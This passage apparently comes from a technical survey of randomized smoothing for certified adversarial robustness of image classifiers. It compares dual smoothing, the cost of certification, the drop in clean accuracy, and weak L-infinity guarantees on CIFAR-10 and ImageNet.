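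The 2025 ImageNet figures come from 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of up to about ten points. The three-point lead at a radius of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the larger leads at 1.5 and 3.0 are probably real.

### A different noise level for each image

All these methods use one noise level $\sigma$ for every image, although some images tolerate much more noise than others. A defender cannot simply choose the best $\sigma$ for each image, because an attacker might change that choice by altering the image, and the proof assumes that $\sigma$ stays fixed.

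In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) solved this by smoothing the choice of $\sigma$ as well. One smoothed classifier selects $\sigma$ and certifies a radius within which the selection cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses that $\sigma$ to classify the image and certifies its own radius. The combined guarantee holds within the smaller of the two radii, and the two classifiers' chances of error are added together.

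This takes about 60% more computation at prediction than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with variable noise by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains were between 8.6% and 17.1%.

### Time and accuracy

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate takes over 1,500 hours. Denoising adds more computation. The 2022 CIFAR-10 system handled 825 copies per second on a faster processor, so 100,000 copies of one image took about two minutes.

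Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but it still ran the network 100 times, while an ordinary classifier runs it once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider this too slow for real-time uses such as driving. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious images. It was 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet, but it can also reject many harmless images. With an allowance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one version rejected 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% when the classifier had been adversarially trained.

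Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce the computation needed for certification. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaced most of the sampling with calculations on the network's output probabilities. They report nearly ten times less computation per image and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, without training on noise. On two small devices, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson, certification ran up to 494 times faster. *RRISE* is designed to predict the radius without running the network on many copies of each new image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation and have "marginal" guarantees, which usually means the guarantees hold on average over many images, not for each one.

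Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used for ImageNet scored 88.6% by itself. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% with the noise level that worked best at a radius of 0.5, and to 60.0% with the level that worked best at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, their classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% to at best 91.2%, even after fine-tuning.

### Weak guarantees for L-infinity

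The certified region is a ball in L2 distance, so it covers some attacks better than others. A radius of 1.0 allows for changing a single value by 255 brightness levels, or about 1,000 values by 8 levels each. It doesn't allow for changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, because that change has an L2 length of 1.74.

In general, an L2 radius of $R$ guarantees an L-infinity limit of only $R/\sqrt d$. The table converts some radii into brightness levels:

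| L2 radius | L-infinity limit, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity limit, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.7/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can make up for some of this, because people and networks can recognise them under stronger noise. A classifier that first averages each 2×2 block of pixels can tolerate twice the noise on an image with twice the width and height, which doubles the certified radius. But $\sqrt d$ doubles too, so the L-infinity guarantee stays the same.

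Other kinds of noise have not solved the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best L-infinity guarantees from smoothing still come from converting L2 guarantees in this way.

How much this matters depends on the limit. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the defender needs an L2 radius of 0.43, and the denoised classifier from 2022 certified 65.5% of images at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. AD-CERT, the student trained with interval bounds, certified about the same share, 65.08%. The denoised classifier was more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.2% against AD-CERT's 79.21%, but AD-CERT used a much smaller network and no extra data, and its guarantee does not depend on sampling.

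At 8/255 the defender needs a certified radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of images even at the smaller radius of 1.5, well below AD-CERT's 35.84%. Later methods would do better, but the best of those in the CIFAR-10 comparison had already fallen to 46.6% at a radius of 1.0.
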